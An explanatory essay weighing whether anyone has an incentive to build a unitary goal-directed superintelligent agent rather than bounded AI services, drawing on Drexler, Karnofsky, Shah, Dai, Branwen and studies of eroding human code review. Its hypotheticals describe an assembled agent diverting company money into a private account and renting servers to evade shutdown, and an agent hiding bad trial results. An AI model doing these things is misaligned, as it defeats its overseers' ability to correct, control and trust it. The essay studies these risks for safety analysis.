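# Is There an Incentive to Build Superintelligent AI as a Single Goal-Directed Agent?

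## What exactly is being asked?

Superintelligent AI is hypothetical AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. It could be a single agent, meaning one system that pursues its own aims for years and acts in the world to achieve them. It could also be a set of advisers, forecasting programs and specialised services, each of which does what a person asks and then stops. The single agent is more worrying, so it matters whether anyone would have good reason to build it when the alternatives would be just as intelligent. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) ask whether systems "built like unitary goal-directed agents" have features that offer "a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems".

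Cottier and Shah mapped disagreements about AI safety in a diagram where each box holds a disputed hypothesis and arrows show which hypotheses support which others. This hypothesis matters a good deal because, if the first very capable system is an agent that resists correction, its makers may get only one attempt. Researchers who expect that tend to want something close to a mathematical proof that the system will behave. If superintelligence arrives in some other form, people have a better chance of noticing and repairing faults as they go.

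"Broadly superintelligent" describes what a system can work out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". One could test for this with written exams, and a program that answered hard questions in medicine, law and engineering better than any specialist would pass, even if it sat idle between questions. The definition doesn't require the system to start anything on its own. The system also doesn't have to be one program, since Carlsmith allows many smaller systems to supply the advanced abilities together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, also treats generality as a separate property that comes in degrees.

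The word "other" in Cottier and Shah's question therefore means that an agent has to outperform advisers and services with the same intelligence behind them, such as the collection of bounded AI services that Eric Drexler has proposed. Outperforming today's chatbots or a human professional is not enough to show the advantage they ask about.

### Acting, unity and open-ended goals

The phrase "unitary goal-directed agent" bundles three properties together: the system acts, it is one system, and its goals have no finishing point.

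Here, software acts when it changes something without a person carrying out the step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides this into autonomy (how far a system proceeds without direction) and efficacy (how much it can affect). In the paper's example, one financial adviser program can only recommend trades, while another executes transactions worth millions. Both qualities come in degrees, and a system that never acts directly may still matter a great deal. The paper's scale ranks sweeping influence through human intermediaries level with moderate direct influence on the physical world.

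Whether an AI system acts as an agent depends largely on how people configure it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a coding agent that can take many steps from a single prompt, and attributes its autonomy to how it is configured rather than to its tools. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

In a unitary system, all the abilities serve one set of goals. The alternative in Cottier and Shah's map is a collection of modular systems with distinct interfaces. One module might write a contract and another check it, without either serving a larger purpose of its own.

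Goals are the hardest of the three to define. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table now loses to any half-competent opponent. On this account, goal-directedness lets an observer predict a system's behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve its goal.

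Even the searching program's goal is limited to the game. It can determine every move for ten minutes and then end. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes "episodic" from "ongoing" planning. A system may plan skilfully once someone gives it a task and have no objectives otherwise. Motivations can be even narrower than this. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) counts a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code as a motivation, though it is clearly not a long-term goal.

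Open-ended goals are riskier because of instrumental subgoals. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a distant goal has reason to seek them. A system with an hour's work to do has much less use for them, although it may still have reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

Cottier and Shah include the acquisition of power and resources in their definition of "goal-directed". Shah's earlier essay treats it as a consequence of goal-directedness, which is better here because including it in the definition would settle by definition whether such systems are dangerous.

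Five examples show how the three properties come apart.

| System | Does it act? | Is it one system? | Does it have open-ended goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No, it displays a route | Yes, a narrow one | No |
| Chatbot without tools | No, the reader decides what to do with the answer | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, it edits files and runs programs | Yes | No, the job ends when the code works |
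| Team of coding agents | Yes | Usually not, since each has its own assignment | No |
| Imagined AI that runs a company indefinitely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The team's row is the debatable one. If the team's members are copies of one model, share a memory and follow one plan, an observer might reasonably treat them as a single system. Carlsmith also explicitly allows a planner to consist of many parts that do no planning themselves. But even a closely coordinated team with a deadline lacks the third property.

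Only the last row is a unitary goal-directed agent in the full sense, and most evidence of commercial demand concerns the rows above it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy one billion agents by the end of 2025 to handle customer tasks. This target strongly suggests that Salesforce expects buyers for systems that act, but it isn't evidence for building one system rather than many, and customer tasks such as refunds have narrowly bounded goals.

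This is easy to miss because the word "agent" has more than one meaning. Among the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, one from 1997 describes a system pursuing "its own agenda", while another from 1999 describes systems that meet "their design objectives". People still use the word for both. Arguments about incentives can also shift between different kinds of system. Carlsmith's case for concern includes the premise that there will be strong incentives to build highly capable systems that plan and that understand what they could do with power over people. He does not require those systems to be unitary, or their goals to be long-term. An economy full of brilliant planners that each stopped when its project ended could make his premise true without answering Cottier and Shah's question.

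### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

The classic alternative to an agent is a tool. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

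Karnofsky then describes tool and agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate from existing data which action would score highest on some measure. The tool's second step is to show the user that action, along with its likely intermediate results and other options that score well. The agent's second step is to execute the action. Watson, the IBM computer that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could run as an agent by speaking its answer or as a tool by listing its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky argues that programmers can choose the tool wherever they can separate the two steps, which he thinks they can do in nearly all modern software. His intuition is that intelligence in general works this way, but he admits he is not highly confident in it.

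Karnofsky answers three objections. The first is that an AI that rewrites its own code must end up as an agent. He replies that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The second is that good scoring may require fresh data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replies that the tool can display a recommendation to collect more, and that people can stop reviewing particular steps once those steps have proved reliable. The third is that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before a rival did. Karnofsky does not really dispute this incentive, which is a considerable concession on the present question. He says that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down for safety theory either, so security measures would have to stop such people from launching an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen later attacked the proposal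 more directly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent.

Karnofsky's distinction is much clearer about acting than about goals. If P is the shortest drive home, a program that executes its answer instead of displaying it is a self-driving car, which stops in the driveway. If P is a company's profit over the next fifty years, and the program repeats the calculation every morning with new data, the executing version comes close to the AI that runs a company indefinitely. Both programs are agents by Karnofsky's test, but they differ in P and in whether the calculation repeats, neither of which depends on whether the program displays or executes its answer.

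Karnofsky describes a tool as having no motivations, but removing the "execute" step does not guarantee that. Carlsmith says that a system that only answers questions can be an agentic planner if it selects its answers to promote an objective, whereas one that merely writes a business plan on request is not. The first kind of system would look like a tool from the outside, since it would only display text.

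### Three ways an agent might come about

People might build unitary goal-directed agents because they want them. Profit is the obvious motive, but Cottier and Shah also mention that people may find agents easier to think about, or may want to create something human-like for its own sake. They label this box an incentive.

Cottier and Shah put agents that nobody set out to make in a separate box. Training searches a vast range of possible systems for one that performs well, and the one it finds might pursue a goal of its own. The precedent they give is natural selection, which favoured reproductive success but produced humans, who often pursue pleasure even when that means having fewer children.

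Their third possibility is "convergent rationality", the idea that any sufficiently capable system will come to behave like a rational agent, however it started out. Grace (2021) defends a version of this against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments hold, roughly, that a system with inconsistent preferences defeats its own purposes. Grace concludes that they create some pressure towards "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

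Only the first of these is an incentive. If people build agents because agents are profitable, a cheaper substitute or a legal penalty could change their minds. Neither would help much if agents emerge from projects whose developers believed they were building tools.

The distinction between an incentive and an accident is less clear with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that receive a higher numerical reward. Developers may choose RL because it produces better code or better chess, without wanting a system that has goals. Carlsmith suggests that, given the techniques available, building planners with a broad understanding of the world may be the most efficient way to get valuable work done, even where other designs are possible. If developers know this and go ahead, that efficiency counts as an incentive to build agents, but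 if the goals appear without their knowledge, the result is an accident.

### When an advantage becomes an incentive

An advantage gives someone a reason to build only if it is large enough. Cottier and Shah note that agents might be more efficient and still be so risky or difficult to build that people would do better to settle for services. In symbols, a builder has an incentive when

$$\Delta V > \Delta C + p \cdot L$$

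where ΔV is the extra value of the agent over the best alternative, ΔC is the extra cost of making and supervising it, p is the added probability of a serious accident, and L is the loss the builder would suffer from one.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a set of AI services would, and cost $2 million more to run. If the agent adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and the agent is still the better choice by $3 million. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $10 million, and the services are better by $2 million. A commenter on *AI safety without goal directed behavior* draws the hopeful conclusion that a risk of catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient, so safer rivals don't have to perform as well to compete with it.

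The same commenter concedes that people might build the agent anyway because they underestimate the danger or are racing one another. The formula also includes only the builder's own losses. If the accident in the example would cost everyone else $5 billion, a 1% annual chance of it means an expected harm to others of $50 million a year. That is five times what the agent earns, but the company still has an incentive to build it.

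## Could a collection of AI services do everything an agent could?

If a collection of AI services could do all the work of a single superintelligent agent, there would be little commercial reason to build the agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues that such a collection, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), could do all of that work. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely in response to AI safety researchers who pictured superintelligence as an agent.

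A service in this sense is a task that a system performs for a client, within limits on time and resources. Translation is one of his main examples. A superintelligent translator might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, which all help with difficult texts, but it would still take in a text, output a translation and stop.

### Where new services come from

A fixed set of services would soon get a request that none of them could handle, whereas a general agent could learn to handle it. Drexler replies that developing a new ability is itself a task that a service can do.

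He argues that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task. Since the parts of AI research that still need humans are human tasks, he concludes that people will be able to gradually automate all of AI research too.

AI research divides into jobs such as designing training algorithms, writing tests and designing chips, and none of these requires a system that can do everything. Some of this work was already partly automated when Drexler wrote. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning to find better designs for neural networks and better rules for training them, though humans still had to specify the range of designs to search.

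Once enough of this research runs automatically, a client can ask for an ability that doesn't exist yet. One service works out what the client wants and asks about anything unclear. Others propose a design, train it and test it. The client gets the finished system, and another service monitors its performance and passes the results on for the next version. Better AI also speeds up the research, so progress can accelerate without any one system rebuilding itself, roughly as engineers use better machine tools to make better machine tools.

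The collection as a whole therefore has general ability, and no single service needs it. Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

This arrangement separates learning from doing, which go together in people. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and so can an AI system that has stopped learning. The separation also lets a developer of self-driving cars pool millions of miles of experience a day and train one improved version for the whole fleet, whereas a car that learned alone would have only its own trips to learn from.

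The argument is valid, and anyone who expects superintelligence probably accepts its starting assumption that AI can automate every human task. But it doesn't show how well or how cheaply the automated parts would work together. Coordination is a human task too, so AI could presumably automate it, but a single agent might still coordinate its own abilities better. Drexler comes close to making the answer true by definition when he writes that anyone who thinks an agent could offer services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. If "comprehensive" means everything, the services can do everything. A buyer would still care whether they do it as well as an agent for the same price, which depends largely on whether specialised systems can match an integrated one.

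### Why agents would offer "no compelling value"

Drexler concludes that AGI agents, meaning systems that improve their own abilities without limit and pursue goals in the world, "offer no compelling value". He thinks automated research can improve AI without any system modifying itself, and that the resulting services cover whatever an agent would have been useful for. He therefore rejects the two reasons people have thought such an agent almost unavoidable, which are that self-improving AI would turn into one and that its usefulness would make it irresistible. Customers who want a car driven, a spacecraft designed or a theorem proved pay for the result and don't care whether an agent produced it.

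In the inequality from the previous section, this means that ΔV, the agent's extra value, is about zero. The $10 million a year that the agent earned in the example would disappear. ΔC, its extra cost, is positive, because Drexler thinks an agent is harder to build. Its makers would still have to create every ability, and they would also have to combine them all in one autonomous system. If the agent adds no value, even a tiny risk of an accident is a reason to prefer services. Drexler calls the incentive to build such agents "remarkably small".

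Drexler's view is compatible with a world full of agents. He writes, "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world," and he counts stable agents with a definite task as one more kind of service. Salesforce's target of a billion customer-service agents is consistent with this view. Drexler holds that the research system can produce agents but does not need to be one. He accepts that there is demand for systems that act, and argues against the other two properties, unity and open-ended goals.

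Drexler's claim is also limited to practical incentives such as profit, military competition and human welfare. He expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to push people towards open-ended, human-like agents anyway, and he thinks AGI will probably arrive unless somebody actively prevents it. Cottier and Shah, who posed this question, count the wish to create something human-like as an incentive, so by their definition Drexler admits that an incentive exists. He also admits that CAIS would make it easier to act on that incentive, since services that can build anything can build an agent. He hopes superintelligent security services would already be in place by then.

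Another difficulty is that open-ended goals remain even when every AI system has a bounded task. Drexler says it would be natural for the organisations that use the services to pursue resources and power. A company wants profit this year and every year after, and it may well ask for a system whose job has no end date either. His argument shows that the company could meet each need with a separate service as it arose, but not that it would prefer to keep issuing the requests itself.

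### Developing a drug with services

Drexler considers medical research because it looks like a hard case for his argument. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would sensibly treat curing cancer as one task, and lists the kinds of work involved, from modelling biological systems to allocating money. The table shows one way a company developing a new arthritis tablet could divide such work. The stages and numbers are only illustrative.

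| Service | Receives | Returns | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company's request, and its answers to questions about patients and side effects | A written specification | The conversation |
| Biology | The specification and published research | A ranked list of proteins that the drug could block, with the evidence for each | Its working notes |
| Design | One protein and a limit on toxicity | 200 candidate molecules with their predicted properties | Thousands of rejected molecules |
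| Review | The 200 candidates, without the name of the system that designed them | Objections, and a shortlist of 20 | Its working notes |
| Laboratory | The shortlist, a test procedure and a budget | Measurements | Its instructions, once the tests are done |
| Trial planning | The measurements and the regulator's rules | A proposed trial, for doctors and regulators to approve | Its other draft plans |

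Each service starts its next job with only the information someone gives it. The project still keeps its specification, shortlist and measurements, in files that people can read. Drexler also allows for a shared library of past designs. He regards control over what a system retains as one of the main ways to constrain it, and here no service retains anything privately.

Suppose the shortlisted molecules keep failing because they damage the liver, and no existing service can predict this. A development service receives the laboratory's measurements and a description of the missing ability. It trains a program to predict liver damage, tests it on molecules held back from training, and returns it for the design service to use. Where an agent would have learned about livers, the chain gains a new component, and the development service's job ends.

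Dividing the work among services matters most when there is bad news. An agent whose single goal was to win approval for the drug would have a reason to hide a worrying liver result in the eighth year of the project. The laboratory service would have no such reason, provided that nobody trains it on whether the drugs it tests win approval. People also stay involved at the riskiest points, if only because the law requires them to approve experiments on patients.

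The weak point is project management. Someone has to decide when to give up on a protein and how to divide the money, and Drexler includes project management and resource allocation among the tasks AI could take over. An AI manager that ran for ten years, read every file and hired the other services would look a lot like an agent. The company could divide this job too. For example, a new service could review the project every month and propose changes to a human director. But a company in a hurry could skip the director and send the proposals straight to the other services.

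### Assembling an agent from the parts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pressed this objection in an online exchange with Shah after the report came out in 2019. He asked why someone wouldn't connect some AI services into an agent as soon as the services were good enough.

Shah answered with a system of two parts. A plan maker spends an hour planning a long task, and a plan executor carries out the next step of the current plan. Each part counts as a service because its job is bounded, and together they could tackle almost any task. Shah claimed that the combination would still lack instrumental subgoals such as acquiring resources, because nothing in it had been optimising for the long term.

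Dai didn't see why. Even with only an hour to think, the plan maker could respond to a request for a cure for cancer with a plan that would kill everyone, or one that involved deceiving people who might object. A human who read the plan could reject it. But Dai was imagining a builder who wanted an agent quickly and had removed whatever made the plans suitable for human readers, so that they could go directly to a machine.

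Shah agreed that he had been wrong about this. He now thought the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service that wrote it. He felt this made the problem easier to handle, though he could not really say why. Dai then asked what the difficulty was, if all anyone had to do was connect the plan maker to the executor and the executor to the internet, where it could call on other services. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent. As he read Drexler, an AGI agent is a system trained as a whole so that all of its intelligence serves one long-term goal. Nobody has trained the assembled system that way, and its goal depends on what its user asks for.

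Suppose the user asks for as much profit as possible for a company. The plan maker works for an hour and returns 50 steps. Step 12 is to put some of the company's money into an account that only the system can use, and step 13 is to rent servers that will keep a copy of the system running if someone switches off the original. When the executor has finished all the steps, a short script calls the plan maker again with the same request and a summary of progress. Each part of the system works only until its own job is done, but the system as a whole pursues the open-ended goal written in the script, accumulating money and protecting itself from shutdown for as long as the script runs.

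Dai's objection therefore shows that bounded parts don't guarantee a bounded whole. It also weakens Drexler's view of the timing. Drexler says that AGI agents, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs, but attaching an executor to a plan maker doesn't seem to require one. Dai also pointed out that most of the report's arguments show only that agents would not come before services, not that they would come much later.

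Shah also pointed out that the owner of the assembled system can change its goal by editing a line of text, and that the plan maker has had no training that would lead it to resist the edit. The plan is also written down, so a person could read step 13 and strike it out, or a separate model that predicts human approval could flag it. In a unitary agent, the same intention might exist only as patterns of numbers inside a neural network. Shah did not claim that this clearly solved any major problem, since a builder can leave the checks out. But he suggested that if checking plans is easy enough, it could become normal practice, and then few people would gain much by abandoning it.

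Dai's objection supports Drexler's claim about value but makes it much less comforting. If a short script is enough to turn services into something that behaves like an agent, a company that wants such behaviour has less reason to spend money on training a unitary agent. But a world in which nobody built a unitary agent could still contain many agents assembled from services. Shah never accepted the claim about value. He expected integrated systems to overtake collections of services at most tasks once developers had enough data and computing power.

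### From specialised systems to specialised roles

In his report, Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. A month after it appeared, OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they soon proved useful for many jobs that nobody had trained them for individually. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he wrote that the technology had gone in a very different direction from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted well.

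In that review, he accepted that language models had significantly undercut one of his 2019 arguments, though not decisively. He had argued that an agent must fit an enormous range of abilities into a single system, with no clear account of how, and language models had since done much of this. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model can play the part of an agent so well that it becomes one. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable. He thought generality had made specialised services easier to produce, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

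Also in 2023, Drexler proposed organising such models into what he calls an "open agency". Several models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them. A variety of agents then carry out the steps of the chosen plan, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate systems monitor the results so that the plan can change. He names drug development as one task that suits this arrangement. He grants that a unitary agent may be efficient and cause no trouble when playing board games or driving cars.

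Although the roles in an open agency are separate, Drexler says that large models of any level of ability could in principle fill any or all of them. In the drug example, the same model could provide both the design service and the review service, with different instructions for each.

This weakens one of the controls he proposed in 2019, which was to limit what a service knew. A design program that had never learned about regulators could not plan to mislead them, but a general model knows about regulators whatever job it is doing. The limits now have to come from its instructions, its access, and the systems that check its work, all of which are easier to change or remove than years of specialised training.

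Drexler argues that merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and only appear simpler, because large projects need different skills and clear lines of accountability. This is sensible, and human organisations do tend to separate the people who spend money from the people who audit them. But they do so partly because humans get tired, can't read every file and have careers to protect. Drexler offers no measurements showing that AI systems would benefit as much from the same separation.

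Drexler's more recent writing is more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from the winter of 2025–26 that draws together two years of articles, he describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do their tasks. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism central to his perspective. He writes that people may develop unified, goal-pursuing AI, but he claims that high capability doesn't require it.

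### The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026

Drexler was right that AI would mostly reach people as a service. Companies train a model, release a fixed version and sell access to it, and a typical user gives it a job that ends. The essay itself is an example. Drexler says Claude, a general-purpose model, identified and summarised the main ideas of his earlier articles, and that he directed the revisions and edited the result. The separation of learning from doing has also largely held, although many products now save notes that let a model with fixed internals carry information from one session to the next. The private forgetting in the drug example is therefore a choice by the product's designers.

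Drexler was wrong about specialisation, at least for work that people do with text and code. In 2019 he expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking to come from "substantially distinct computational systems", or at least thought that they readily could. General-purpose models now translate, prove theorems and look for security flaws, often with only a change of instructions. Separate systems are still used in areas such as protein design and robot control, which he mentioned in his 2023 review. This error weakens his safety argument less, because he never required a service to have narrow knowledge. He describes a superintelligent translator with very broad knowledge and considers it safe because its task is bounded.

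Drexler's prediction about AI research has been more accurate. Language models were already producing training data for other language models in 2023, and AI companies now use coding agents to develop new models. None of this required an agent to rewrite itself. However, he described AI development as a set of loosely connected specialised tasks and said that general-purpose, self-transforming agents would have no natural role in it. Coding agents are general-purpose and do have a role, but they aren't self-transforming and their assignments end, so his prediction holds if read strictly.

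According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, systems with many components have become dominant, and today's "agentic" products organise work on tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. Here Drexler is assessing his own forecast. In support he quotes a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. That statement predates all of the models in question, and "increasingly" is weaker than "dominant". A system with many components can also consist of one general model that does nearly all of the thinking, with a search engine and some ordinary software attached. Such a system gives little support to the idea that general ability comes from a collection of specialists.

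The claim of "no compelling value" remains untested because nobody has superintelligent services or a superintelligent agent to compare. The commercial success of bounded agents doesn't count against the claim, because Drexler always expected such agents to succeed. But in 2023 he also thought people would probably develop general agents despite their reduced value, and he attributed their appeal to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. If such motives are enough to get an agent built, the lack of a good economic reason won't prevent it.

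It is also less clear than it was in 2019 whether today's collections count as many systems or one. Copies of a model can have different assignments, but they have the same training and are likely to share its faults. In criticising agents, Drexler noted an argument that superintelligent agents with shared knowledge and objectives would become so alike that they could not usefully check one another, and he presented diverse services as the remedy. An open agency in which one model fills every role has much the same weakness. A reviewer that shares the designer's training may overlook the same liver damage. The company could use a different developer's model as the reviewer, but it would then have to pay for a second model when the first can already do both jobs.

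## What is gained by taking the human out of the loop?

A drug company that removed its human director would save her salary and the days she spends reading the AI manager's proposals. A human in the loop is someone like her, who must approve or carry out a step before the process can continue. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that economic pressure will keep pushing such people out, because customers want outcomes instead of advice and because people are slow.

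Investors want profit, and a tip that expires in a few microseconds is of little use to them. Someone who looks up a route wants to arrive, preferably without having to drive. Branwen concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". This is clearly true of errands, but less obviously true of choices that people like to make themselves, such as whether to have an operation or which house to buy. For those, good advice may be what they want to pay for.

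Drexler could accept the argument about errands, since the services in his model can act too.

### How much a human slows the work

For his argument about speed, Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Applied to a job that a human and a machine share, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

where S is how many times faster the whole job becomes, h is the human's share of the original time, and k is the speed-up of everything else.

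| Speed-up of everything else (k) | Speed-up of the whole job when h = 0.5 | Speed-up of the whole job when h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

Branwen's example is a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's trading speed. If the human accounts for a tenth, the most it can do is make trading ten times as fast.

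The law also explains why removing the human may seem pointless at first. Suppose a person spends one hour of a ten-hour job checking the result. If software does the other nine hours of work twice as fast, the job takes five and a half hours, and dropping the check would save 18% of that. If software does that work 100 times as fast, it takes only about five minutes, but the check still takes an hour, so dropping it makes the job about 12 times faster. Branwen therefore expects firms to replace the human eventually, even if the AI is worse in many other respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

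However, Amdahl's law describes the time that one job takes. A company with many jobs can let its software start the next one while a person checks the last, and it can hire more checkers. Checking then costs money but doesn't delay the other jobs. The law applies fully only where a delay of seconds matters, as in trading, or where each step has to wait for approval of the one before.

People can also reduce h without reducing it to zero, by having a human step in less often. If a coding agent takes 50 steps and its user spends a minute approving each one, the approvals take 50 minutes. If the user instead spends ten minutes reading a plan at the start, the agent can carry out all 50 steps without stopping.

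### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to keep a check depends on what it prevents as well as on how long it takes. A company that cares only about its own money should keep one when

$$c < p \cdot L$$

where c is the cost of the check, including any delay, p is the chance that it prevents an error, and L is the loss that the error would have caused.

The incentive to remove the human differs from task to task, even when the same model does all of them. Suppose it costs $50 to have a person check an AI agent's action, and the check has a 1% chance of preventing an error. Since 1% of $5,000 is $50, the company should keep the check only if the error would cost more than $5,000. A shop might therefore sensibly let the agent issue refunds by itself and still have someone approve every payment to a new supplier.

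The chance p is the chance that the AI makes a mistake multiplied by the chance that the person notices it. Better AI lowers the first chance. It may well lower the second too, because people who rarely find a mistake stop looking carefully and lose the skill to recognise one.

Branwen's clearest example is advanced chess, in which teams of humans and computers play one another. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to look for blunders. Later, the computers suggested the moves, and humans added a lot by choosing among them. From about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. Once a person introduces more errors than they prevent, even very high stakes cannot justify keeping that person in the loop.

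Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and faults that affect many systems at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there". These exceptions are larger than he suggests. If a human check has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, it is worth $10,000, which is enough to pay for a very careful review. But hardly any company can tell whether its own chance is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. L also leaves out other people's losses, so a check that mainly protects them may fail the test.

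### What happened to code review

Software companies offer the best evidence so far, because programmers normally review one another's work and keep a record of the reviews. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a target for engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

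Output per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After controlling for company-wide changes each month, the main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This estimate is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that such methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for a typical firm, because the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

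Reviewers could not keep up, because the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Towards the end, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

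This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. As AI made the writing faster, checking took up a growing share of the time, and the company cut the checking, though nobody had announced a plan to remove humans from review. Branwen described a similar change in the US drone programme. The Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the pilots' control was turning into rubber-stamping.

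It is harder to judge whether the company was right. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that the missing reviews would have prevented few obvious errors. But that measure misses security holes, outages, and code that nobody will understand in three years. The company immediately sees the hours it saves, but it may not see the losses until much later and may never connect them with the missing reviews. A manager who uses this evidence to compare c with p × L will tend to remove too many checks.

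Public software projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor instead of by pull request. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of their low rate.

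*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a human and an AI together closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is odd if people drop checks only where checking isn't worth the effort, because these contributors are presumably more likely to make mistakes that a reviewer would catch. They may have been doing easier jobs, though the study did not establish this. If they weren't, it seems that people sometimes stop checking simply because there is too much to read.

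### More code, but few more releases

If people are the bottleneck, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many were probably using AI privately.

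The researchers followed three generations of coding tools. The first completes a line as the programmer types, the second works alongside the programmer, and the third can take an assignment and work on it alone. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases of finished software. The gap was wider for the second generation alone, which increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

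Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. Their full model has several stages, but a single stage is enough to show the effect. If code and human effort start with equal weight and human effort doesn't change, output is

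$$Y = \left(0.5\,x^{-3} + 0.5\right)^{-1/3}$$

where x is the amount of code compared with before and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26%.

In this simplified version, a company that has almost tripled its code has almost nothing to gain from producing more. If it could also automate the human's part and expand it by the same factor, output would rise by 180% instead of 24%. That difference is a strong incentive to take people out of the process, and it grows as the AI's part improves.

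But besides approving code, people also decide what software is worth making, and a company that stopped reviewing code would still need someone, or something, to do that well. Customer demand is also a limit. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were being released overall, but the total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Removing a reviewer would not have produced more users in either case.

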